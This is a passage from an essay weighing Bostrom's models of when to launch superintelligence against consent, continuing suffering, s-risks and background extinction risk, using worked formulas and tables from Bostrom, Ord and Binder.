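Bostrom expects life after a successful launch to be better as well as longer. If it is twice as good, the waits shorten further, to 6.7 years when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year and to zero when it falls by 1 per cent. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, people facing a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year should still wait until it drops to about 34 per cent, because waiting improves their chance of getting that life.

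Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. To account for this, Bostrom uses the utility function u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is the discounted amount of good life and γ measures aversion to risk. He takes γ = 0.26 from research on how people value extra years of life. When the model includes this risk aversion as well as discounting and a better quality of life, the wait in the 50 per cent example is 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is about 21 per cent. Someone who found a one-in-five chance of killing everyone plainly unacceptable would have to be far more averse to risk than this, or care about something other than years of good life.

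The death rate in the model is a more serious problem. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but the actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. People have 40 years left on average, and most will die towards the end of that period. The model spreads the deaths evenly, which makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. With the actual death rate in the formula, the threshold in the 50 per cent example falls from 19 to 6 per cent and the wait grows from 9.4 to about 20 years. The correct figures lie somewhere between these, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. At 1 per cent progress a year, the risk below which an immediate launch is best falls from 69 to about 39 per cent.

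The loss from delay also varies widely around the average. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries already have the death rate that the model assigns to everyone after launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting another year. The old and the ill bear nearly all the loss, which matters even more if the worst off should have priority.

Bostrom's more elaborate version has two phases. The first lasts until a sufficiently capable system exists, and the second is any deliberate pause before its full deployment. He expects safety to improve fastest at the start of the second phase, because researchers can finally study the actual system and use it to help with their work. In his examples the risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for almost four months and by 25 per cent over the following year, which nearly halves it. Progress slows after that. In many cases the best pause lasts between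 a few months and a few years. If the system is five years away, and a risk of 50 per cent falls by 5 per cent a year until then, the best pause is 1.3 years. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should often shorten the first phase if they can, to reach the most productive period sooner, and then pause before full deployment.

A burst of progress on engineering faults is plausible because they show up when researchers test the system. Progress on philosophical questions would speed up in the same way only if the system were good at philosophy, which Dai and others doubt. Another version of the model, in which decision-makers run safety tests and launch sooner if the system keeps passing, has the same limitation, because nobody has such a test for philosophical answers.

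### Mistakes that kill nobody

In these models, a launch fails only if it kills people who are alive now, and a philosophical mistake might kill none of them. Everyone could get 1,400 healthy years while digital minds suffered unnoticed, or while one generation fixed its values for all later ones, and either outcome would count as a complete success. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue that people can greatly influence the long-term future in ways other than preventing existential catastrophe, including by affecting how values, institutions and the distribution of power become locked in.

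Bostrom explicitly limits the paper to what he calls mundane considerations and leaves out arcane ones, including digital minds with moral status, unorthodox decision theories and infinite ethics. Several of these are questions Dai wants answered. The paper therefore shows what existing people would lose by waiting for philosophy, but it cannot show whether the wait would be worth it, because it leaves out most of the questions the philosophy is meant to answer.

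Some philosophical or political mistakes would also harm people alive today without killing them. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short LessWrong post, lists the neglect of outcomes worse than extinction as one of the paper's two main weaknesses, and suggests that voters could easily imagine their political enemies winning permanently. Another commenter feared that a few powerful people would use obedient AI to keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If a failed launch brought 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, rather than death, the 97 per cent limit would fall to about 49 per cent.

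In the forum discussion, Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which moral theories have seats according to how plausible they are. This raises the question of how much his results would change if the other theories got a small share of the vote.

One commenter tested this by rerunning the timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the purely selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. People who accept 1,008 years instead can wait about 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 per cent. In every case the commenter tried, willingness to give up a tenth of life expectancy delayed the launch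 by at least four years, and willingness to give up half delayed it by at least 28 years.

Life expectancy changes slowly around the best launch date, so people can greatly reduce the risk of extinction by waiting longer, while giving up only a modest amount of their own life expectancy. The short waits in Bostrom's analysis therefore depend on giving future generations almost no weight. But this reasoning holds only if the risk falls at a reasonable rate during the delay. If philosophical progress is close to zero, waiting longer has almost no benefit for anyone.

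It is disputed whether real people care that much about the distant future. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that governments plan for climate change over decades and for nuclear waste over centuries. Bostrom replied that they spend far more on the present population and often leave debts to the next generation. Another commenter cited a survey in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. None of this suggests that most people put future generations first, but they could give up a tenth of 1,120 years without doing so, since they would still have 25 times as long to live as they have now.

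Bostrom planned to analyse the timing from the impersonal view as well, but left that for future work, which he warned might never get done. He does not appear to have published it since. Others have studied the impersonal question, including Binder (2021), whose *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs transition risk against background risk for humanity as a whole. It finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble, but that selfish actors should accept larger risks.

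### Whose operation is it?

A forum commenter objected to the 97 per cent result by restating it. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk in his model to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, the simple model treats two deals as equal. In one, there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the other, 97 per cent of people certainly die so that the remaining 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

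Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models allow for more of what people value. He added that there may be moral reasons to distinguish a lottery that picks people to kill from a decision to let technology advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

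The commenter replied that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, for instance, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32 per cent. The second deal would kill about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest. This is a strong objection to the view that only expected years of life matter morally, but it does not show that those years are morally irrelevant. Anyone who rejects both deals still has to decide how many deaths from ordinary causes to accept while waiting.

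Another critic thought the same reasoning would have led any earlier generation to gamble humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. That is wrong for a 1 per cent chance of 1,400 years, which is worth 14 years, less than the 40 years people already expect. But a 4 per cent chance is worth 56 years, so the reasoning would favour taking it, and most people would probably still call that gamble reckless.

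The surgery analogy also assumes that the patient agrees to the operation. This is the main complaint in *Full speed ahead!* by Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. At 58, Häggström has more to gain from an early launch than most people, but he finds the case for hurrying abhorrent. He objects that the analysis leaves out future generations and measures mainly people's well-being, ignoring most of what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000.

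Häggström sees that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent. Jan Kulveit likewise objected that a social planner seemed to be choosing the date of the surgery without asking the patient. Bostrom replied that analysing the trade-offs can help patients choose, whoever makes the final decision. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who should be allowed to act on it. People could also give majority consent, or the public support that the Statement on Superintelligence demands, without settling any philosophy.

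People who die during a halt have not consented to it either. Some commenters argued that a government that forcibly prevents a cure harms the patients who needed it, just as someone who stopped an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head would harm the patient. Others replied that the disease kills these patients and the government only fails to provide a benefit, which is less serious than exposing healthy people to a new danger. If they are right, each death during a delay should count for less, but it would be hard to argue that 62 million deaths a year should count for nothing.

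Häggström and Kulveit also worried about how others would use the paper, and the reader Häggström feared most was Anthropic's chief executive. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put his summary of it under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" in *Import AI 445* on 16 February 2026 (Clark, 2026).

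### Cures without superintelligence

All these calculations attribute the medical benefit to launching superintelligence. If weaker AI could provide much of it, people would lose less from a halt. Ord's proposal to develop narrower and safer tools relies on this possibility. Doctors and researchers could also keep using existing models while governments restricted more capable ones. In 2025, researchers published encouraging results from a small Phase 2a trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine found with AI. A drug that does well at that stage usually still needs a large Phase 3 trial before regulators approve it.

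Rentosertib, a drug for one lung disease, shows that AI well short of superintelligence can help find promising drugs. It also supports Bostrom's view that such AI is unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because treatments must pass long trials and then reach patients around the world. One such drug would make very little difference to the 170,000 deaths that occur each day. MIRI's proposed limit would give up more medical progress than a ban on superintelligence alone, because it would prevent anyone from training even another GPT-4.

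Medical progress from any source means fewer people die during a delay, so it justifies a longer one. Take the example where risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. If better treatments halved the death rate before launch, so that people had 80 years left on average, the best wait would grow from 9.4 to 15.3 years. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his two-phase model. In a case where the system already exists and the risk is 80 per cent, the best pause is 6.3 years at present death rates. If deaths fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, it would be 18 years, or about 34 for people who discount the future by only 1.5 per cent a year. Treatments that have not yet arrived could also justify a longer wait. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they might reasonably put off superintelligence for 50, because most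 of them could expect to be alive at the end.

One commenter complained that Bostrom admits all this but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in detail. The launch dates in his main results assume that medicine will not improve much without superintelligence. Others suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or in treatments for ageing would be a good way to justify a longer wait. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing preservation methods work, but hardly anyone uses them, and research on ageing has moved slowly. He also hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which he counts as another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

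Early medical successes could also make a halt harder to sustain. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* predicts a period when AI's biomedical results look extremely promising and the public starts to debate whether to rush ahead for the sake of health. Many of the politicians involved would be old enough to have a personal stake in the outcome.

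## What about the suffering that continues during a delay?

Bostrom's models mainly count years of life, but a delay could also prolong misery for the people who live through it and for animals, which his models leave out.

### How much suffering there is

In 2026, 811 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). The rate has not changed since 2019. Unless growth picks up, the Bank expects more people to be this poor in 2030 than today.

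More than 70 million people with serious illness or injury have pain, breathlessness or other distress that palliative care could relieve. *Towards opioid access without excess* (Rosa, Knaul and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 80 per cent of those in need cannot get opioid medicines such as morphine. Over 50 million of them live in low- and middle-income countries. In 2023, 10.6 million children had such suffering, 14 per cent of everyone affected, according to UCLA's *Report Reveals a Significant Global Palliative Care Gap Among Children*.

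The numbers for animals are far larger. People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. Fish farms killed about 130 billion fish in 2022, though Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* gives a range of 86 to 180 billion. Mood and Brooke (2024) estimate from the weight of the catch that fishing fleets caught another 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year between 2000 and 2019.

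A count of deaths doesn't measure how badly the animals lived. Green Queen, a food-industry news site, reports an estimate that 74 per cent of farmed land animals live on factory farms, and 94 per cent of all farmed animals, including fish. Meat chickens on these farms grow so fast that many struggle to stand after six weeks, according to Our World in Data (2024).

There may be tens or hundreds of billions of birds, at least trillions of fish and around ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects in the wild, but any of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Nobody knows whether insects feel anything. Many species produce thousands of young, most of which die within days, so some writers think there is more suffering than pleasure in nature, but this is disputed.

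There is no agreed way to add these harms together. A critic who calls delay intolerable because of animal suffering has taken a position on which beings matter and how much. That is one of the questions advocates of caution want answered first.

### Is waiting unjust to the worst off?

Most people who recommend decades of reflection have enough to eat and access to a doctor. The people who would suffer most during the wait are those living on $3.00 a day or dying without morphine. It seems unjust to make them suffer longer for a precaution that mainly protects people with more to lose.

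Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch than his other models do. People with bad lives have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and those who are old or ill cannot wait for better odds. His conclusion holds even though poor countries have younger populations, who can wait longer, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

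Suppose, for example, that there are only two people and that AI would improve their lives without lengthening them. One has a welfare of 2 units a year and the other has 8. A successful launch raises both to 10, and a failed one kills both. On average, the first person gains if the risk of failure is below 80 per cent, but the second gains only if it is below 20 per cent. A planner who weighs their interests equally would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. If the planner gives the first person's interests three times the weight, the limit rises to 65 per cent.

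The result changes if priority goes to whoever ends up worst off. People killed by a failed launch lose everything they had left, so they end up worse off than almost anyone who is poor today. If the planner gives extra weight to low welfare by adding up the square roots of what each person ends up with, counting death as zero, the limit falls to 33 per cent. So prioritarianism supports an earlier launch if the extra weight depends on people's present condition, but it can support a longer wait if the weight depends on how they end up.

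The best launch date also depends on how age affects whether someone counts as badly off. Giving priority to people with few years left favors the old and moves the date earlier, while giving priority to people who have lived only a short time favors the young and moves it later. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. Two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time.

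The "full cup" view is a bigger problem for Bostrom. It holds that dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little, just as there is no point in pouring more water into a full cup. A successful launch then brings a smaller benefit, because very long lives are worth much less. Young people have the most to lose from a failed launch, which could deprive them of a normal lifespan, and they also get priority because they have not yet had one. Bostrom accepts that the best delay would be significantly longer on this view.

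He answers that the view confuses age with the problems that now come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing health. A healthy 90-year-old with friends and plans would have good reason to want more years. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive even in poor health. It doesn't refute the related "fair innings" view that a person who dies young has been cheated of a fair share of life. A 20-year-old may have a stronger claim to more years even if an 80-year-old values her life highly.

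### Remedies that already exist

The argument from injustice assumes that the worst off would receive the benefits of advanced AI. Morphine is a discouraging precedent. It is cheap and off patent, and the World Health Organization has listed it as an essential medicine since 1977. Yet the richest tenth of countries receive 90 per cent of the opioid medicines distributed worldwide, while the poorer half receive 1 per cent. Rosa and colleagues blame this mainly on bad policy. Manufacturers also limit production because morphine earns them little profit and exposes them to legal risk.

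Much poverty is also avoidable with existing means. The World Bank calculates that 243 million fewer people would be in extreme poverty today if poverty had kept falling as fast as it did, without advanced AI, between 2000 and 2013. The Bank also estimates that raising poor workers' earnings to the level of similar workers who are not poor could cut extreme poverty by nearly half. Meanwhile, aid grants aimed at reducing poverty fell by 8.7 per cent in 2024, to $19.1 billion, or 0.02 per cent of donor countries' income, according to the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty*.

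A delay to AI would not be the only cause of the suffering that continues during it. A critic can reply that we should judge the delay by what people will do rather than what they could do. If governments will neglect the poor anyway, and AI would have rescued them in 2035, then a delay until 2045 would mean ten more years of misery for them, even though the governments are also to blame.

That reply is correct, but it makes the critic's forecast harder to defend, because the governments and companies that have failed to distribute morphine would have a large say in who benefits from AI. If AI made donor countries ten times richer and they still gave 0.02 per cent of their income, these grants would come to about $235 a year for each person now in extreme poverty, compared with about $24 today. That would help a great deal, but it would not end poverty by itself.

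### Suffering that AI could add

AI launched with mistaken values could also make things much worse. Sotala and Gloor (2017) use the term "suffering risk", or s-risk, for a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all past suffering on Earth. They point out that if a civilisation spread through space and even a small fraction of its lives were hellish, the total suffering would be greater than in all of history's atrocities and natural disasters combined. They discuss s-risks that a superintelligence might prevent as well as those it might cause.

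Nobody would have to intend such an outcome. Factory farming causes suffering as a by-product of cheap meat, and settlers could take it to other planets for the same reason. They could treat digital workers just as carelessly, and Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think some digital minds might be sentient. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* warns that other s-risks could be deliberate. A cruel ruler with advanced technology could do far more harm than past dictators did.

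Several writers who care most about suffering are wary of developing AI quickly or undecided about it, though they might be expected to want it as soon as possible. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), for example, Brian Tomasik worries that fast progress will produce extremely powerful tools before society has worked out how to use them well. He suggests that people who want to reduce suffering should try to ease the race to build AI, so that developers take fewer risks and have more time to plan how to avoid suffering in the AI's own computations. He thinks it is probably bad to speed up progress in computer hardware or artificial consciousness, but is unsure about technology and economic growth in general.

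Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who also gives priority to reducing suffering, is more doubtful about a pause. In *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024), he finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do more good than harm, and thinks most advocates of a pause are overconfident. He objects to the common assumption that the future will be good if humans keep control of AI and bad if they lose it, since humans could also use AI to create terrible suffering. He does not oppose campaigns for a pause, but he expects work aimed more directly at preventing the worst outcomes to achieve more.

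Vinding cites Tomasik's estimate of a 52 per cent chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Tomasik warns on his website, Reducing Suffering, that most of his probabilities are quick intuitive guesses, so the exact figure means little. But it shows that someone who has thought about the subject for many years puts the odds close to even.

Lukas Gloor, who wrote about s-risks with Sotala, has argued that altruists should make AI a priority. His argument supports influencing what kind of AI people build, but it does not settle how soon they should build it. Some people argue from s-risks that preventing superintelligence is the safest course, because a superintelligence could cause far more suffering than humans could. Others reply that a pause might give more groups time to build advanced AI, and that conflict between rival AIs could be one of the worst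 sources of suffering.

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. People would still have better and worse moods, but even the worst would be pleasant. If this is possible, every year of delay in developing the technology allows terrible suffering to continue. But Pearce relies mainly on genetic engineering, so a halt to superintelligence would not rule out his project, though it might slow it. His plan would also make irreversible changes to nearly every species, so it raises many of the philosophical questions that advocates of caution want to settle first.

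### Animal farming as a test

In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens uses factory farming to show that people can solve a moral question without acting on the answer. The practice has kept growing regardless of philosophers' views on it. The number of land animals slaughtered rose by 1.85 per cent in 2024, about twice as fast as the human population, according to Faunalytics. Fishcount estimates that the number of farmed fish killed each year grew ninefold between 1990 and 2019.

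Delaying AI until philosophers have the answers would not guarantee that animals are treated better afterwards. Philosophers could finish their work, governments could lift the halt, and companies could then build AI for customers who still want cheap chicken. At recent rates, farmers would kill about 880 billion land animals and 1.3 trillion fish during a ten-year delay. To justify such a delay on the animals' behalf, advocates of caution need a condition for ending it that covers what people and institutions do, as well as what philosophers believe.

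Critics have a similar difficulty, because they can count the harm to those animals against delay only if AI would have saved them. An AI that did what its users wanted might just make factory farming more efficient. Technology helped to create the factory farm, through fast-growing breeds and drugs that keep crowded animals alive. The critics' best argument is that AI could make substitutes, such as meat grown from cells, so cheap and tasty that farms would close without anyone changing their mind. Animals might then benefit much sooner than they would from moral argument. But researchers are already working on these substitutes and may succeed without advanced AI.

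The main obstacle to reducing this suffering may be political. Vinding, in *Making Our Concern for Non-Human Beings Common Knowledge*, argues that many people already care about animals but do not realise how many others do. He wants researchers to document and publicise these attitudes, so that politicians take them seriously and individuals feel able to stand by their values. This work would be useful during a delay and requires neither a finished moral theory nor a superintelligence.

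### A small chance of something much worse

Suppose the world now contains 1 unit of suffering a year and a successful launch of advanced AI would end it. A launch that goes wrong would instead produce 100 units a year for 1,000 years, or 100,000 in total. Launching now has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong. The table shows the expected suffering under several choices. All the numbers are invented, and they leave out everything good that AI might bring.

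| Choice | Suffering before launch | Expected suffering after launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, 2% risk | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wait 10 years, risk falls to 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Wait 10 years, risk stays at 2% | 10 | 2,000 | 2,010 |
| Wait 10 years, risk rises to 3% | 10 | 3,000 | 3,010 |

The ten years of waiting add very little to the total in any row. The wait is worth it if it lowers the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points, since 0.01 per cent of 100,000 is 10. If people could correct the bad outcome after ten years, it would amount to only 1,000 units, and the wait would have to lower the risk by more than one percentage point. The possibility of lock-in therefore greatly strengthens the case for waiting.

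Whether a delay is worth the suffering that continues during it depends mostly on whether waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe. If it doesn't, waiting only adds suffering, however terrible the catastrophe would be. If waiting raises the risk, for instance because less careful developers take the lead, the delay does more harm the worse the catastrophe would be. Advocates of caution therefore have to show that people would use the time to make a catastrophe less likely, not just that it would be terrible. Tomasik's estimate suggests that a pause which only made AI easier for humans to control might do little to reduce suffering, because he is very unsure whether human control would help.

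## Could another catastrophe strike while we wait?

Halting AI would not stop the other threats to civilisation, which make up background risk. Advocates of caution want to wait in order to lower transition risk, the danger of the launch itself, but background risk accumulates in the meantime. If it is 0.1 per cent a year, a century of waiting carries a nearly 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that an aligned superintelligence might have prevented.

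Other technologies raise the same problem. Geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, might permanently reduce the danger from global warming, but it could cause a catastrophe if done badly. How long to prepare for such a step depends partly on how dangerous it is to wait. For humanity as a whole, scientists can put a firm limit on only the natural part of that danger.

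### What humanity's survival shows

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use our species' survival for at least 200,000 years to estimate how high the natural risk of extinction could be. If natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes have a constant chance μ of wiping out humanity each year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, which makes a rate that high unlikely but possible. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival is 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. These limits include undiscovered natural dangers, because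 our ancestors had to survive those too.

Only survivors can do this calculation, which can bias the result. If a species takes a long time to develop science, its scientists will always look back on a long record of survival, however lucky that record was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several versions of this objection and found that the bias usually changes the limits by less than a factor of two. If the extinction rate were very high, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly be those that developed it quickly, so they would see a short record. The bias becomes severe only if science takes an almost fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to develop. They find that implausible, since some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour spread through Europe. The limits also fit the fossil record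 of other mammals.

The method works only for dangers that have stayed the same or declined. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the estimate ignores how old threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. For example, a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The record for nuclear weapons is far too short to be reassuring. Even if they had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year since 1945, humanity would have had about a 45 per cent chance of surviving until now.

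### Estimates for human-made risks

People therefore have to rely on judgement for human-made risks. The most widely cited estimates are in Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives the chance of an existential catastrophe from each cause over the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
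| Other human-made risks, such as a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Without AI, these add up to about 9 per cent a century, or a little under 0.1 per cent a year. Nearly all of that comes from engineered pandemics and the two miscellaneous categories, for which the evidence is weakest. Nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage together contribute only 0.3 per cent a century.

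Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* doubts that anyone can be even that precise. It also points out that Ord does not make clear what "unaligned AI" covers. The category might cover only AI that seizes control, or it might also include AI that faithfully pursues values people would reject after more reflection, the failure that worries advocates of the philosophical standard.

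In *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book came out, Ord reviewed how the risks had changed. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were heading well below the worst projections and scientists had ruled out some of the most extreme estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was nearing expiry and could not be extended again, and a foundation that supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had pulled out.

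Forecasters have since estimated the risk of nuclear war. PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace?* describes a study that drew on more than 150 nuclear experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while the superforecasters gave 1 per cent. Spread over two decades, those estimates are roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year.

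These forecasts can't simply stand in for background risk, because 10 million deaths, though horrifying, would be only about 0.1 per cent of humanity. Some researchers calculate that a war between Russia and the United States could starve more than five billion people by filling the upper atmosphere with smoke, while others expect much less smoke. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. If one such war in a thousand led to extinction, the experts' forecast would imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 400,000 a year.

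Opinions on engineered pandemics differ even more. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is one of the largest in his table, while another pair of researchers called the likelihood of extinction from an engineered organism "extremely low" but did not rule it out. Some possible threats are new. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research toward mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life, because immune systems might not be able to stop them.

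### When to stop waiting

Binder's 2021 model of AI deployment shows how background risk limits the wait. It takes the impersonal view and has a single aim, which is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a good long-run future. A successful launch secures that future and ends all other dangers, while a failed launch means extinction. Let h be the background risk per year and p(t) the probability that a launch after t years goes wrong. The chance of success is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch works:

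W(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting pays as long as 1 − p, the chance of a good launch, grows by a larger fraction each year than h. To get a stopping point, suppose that safety work reduces the launch risk at a steady rate r, so that p = p₀e^(−rt). Another year of work then adds about r × p to the chance of a good launch. The cost is h × (1 − p), the chance that something else destroys humanity first and so prevents a launch that would have worked. Gain and cost are equal when

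p = h / (r + h),

and the risk falls to that level after

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(r + h)/h] years.

The formula resembles the one in Bostrom's person-affecting model, but it uses the chance that humanity dies out instead of the chance that an individual dies. Extinction is much less likely, so the waits are usually much longer.

The table assumes that the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year. An immediate launch would therefore succeed 80 per cent of the time in every row.

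| Background risk per year | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | none | 80% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 79 years | 84% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 301 years | 96% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 746 years | 99.9% |

In the first row, the launch risk is already below the threshold. The second row is closest to Ord's estimates, and waiting there helps surprisingly little. Nearly eighty years of safety work reduces the launch risk by more than half, but there is about an 8 per cent chance that humanity does not survive that long.

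The best wait also depends heavily on h. It is around 190 years if Ord's total is three times too high, which would put background risk at about 0.03 per cent a year, and zero if his total is three times too low. So a critic and an advocate of caution could both accept Ord's estimates, within his own margin of error, and still disagree about whether to launch now or in two centuries.

The people deciding when to launch advanced AI may use a different background risk from humanity's. A government that fears a nuclear attack cares about its own survival, which is less secure than the survival of the species. Suppose that the risk from launching falls by a tenth each year. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity does best to wait until the launch risk is about 1 per cent. A government that faces a 1 per cent chance of destruction each year would launch at about 9 per cent. Publishing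 a new safety technique could then do harm. If it reduced the launch risk from 15 per cent to 8 per cent, the government would launch immediately, although humanity would be better off waiting longer.

### Weighing risk or demanding none

In this model the launch risk never reaches zero. After a thousand years of steady work it would still be about 1 in 110,000, so a rule that demanded zero risk would still forbid the launch. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving that long. A rule that balanced the launch risk against the background risk would allow the launch after 79 years. After a wait of more than about 194 years, a good outcome would be less likely than if the launch had happened immediately.

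This does not depend on safety improving at a steady rate. If h never falls below some fixed level, the chance of surviving the wait shrinks toward zero, so even a perfectly safe launch would eventually come too late to justify the delay. A wait can't be worth it unless the chance of surviving it is at least as high as the chance that an immediate launch would succeed. The best wait is therefore never longer than

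−ln(1 − p₀) / h years.

With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the wait can last at most 223 years if background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and about 194,000 years, which is very long but still finite, if it is 1 in 870,000 a year.

The delay objection is correct about anyone who demands that a launch carry no philosophical risk, because no amount of argument can reduce the chance of a mistake about consciousness or ethics to exactly zero. It does not apply to someone who counts philosophical mistakes, alongside engineering failures, as part of p, the chance that a launch goes wrong. For them, the wait ends when reducing p further would do more harm than good.

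A fixed limit above zero, such as 1 per cent, is less extreme but can still be a bad rule. In the example, launch risk takes about 300 years to fall that far. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the overall chance of success would by then be about 73 per cent, lower than at the start.

### When the rule gives bad advice

Safety work might reduce only some of the launch risk. If five of the original 20 percentage points come from philosophical questions on which nobody makes progress, only the other 15 points fall over time. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent, the best wait drops from 79 years to 55, and the launch goes ahead at a risk of about 14 per cent. A rule requiring a risk below 5 per cent would never allow a launch. As in the person-affecting model, the part of the risk that waiting cannot reduce is no reason to wait.

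It might, however, be a reason never to launch, an option Binder's model can't represent properly. If safety work achieves nothing, an immediate launch is optimal in the model even at a risk of 99 per cent, because a world without superintelligence is certain to end eventually and a 1 per cent chance is better than none. But if nature were the only other danger, humanity could expect to last about 870,000 more years without AI, and the model assigns no value to those years.

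A fairer comparison gives life without AI some value. If humanity were sure to survive without it, people should launch at any risk below 1 − N/A, where N and A are the values of a future without advanced AI and a successful future with it. If humanity would survive indefinitely only with probability S, the limit rises to

1 − S × N/A.

If S, the chance of surviving without AI, is 90 per cent and life without AI would be half as good, people should launch AI at any risk below 55 per cent. If life without AI would be 95 per cent as good, they should launch only if the risk is below about 14 per cent. A society that expected to flourish without superintelligence could therefore weigh the risks carefully and still never launch it.

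For S to be above zero, background risk has to keep falling. If it starts at 0.1 per cent a year and declines by 1 per cent of its value annually, the total risk over all future years is only about 10 per cent. If it levels off, even at a very low rate, S is zero and abstaining only delays the catastrophe. The case for permanent abstention therefore depends on an optimistic forecast about every danger except AI.

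### Waiting alongside weaker AI

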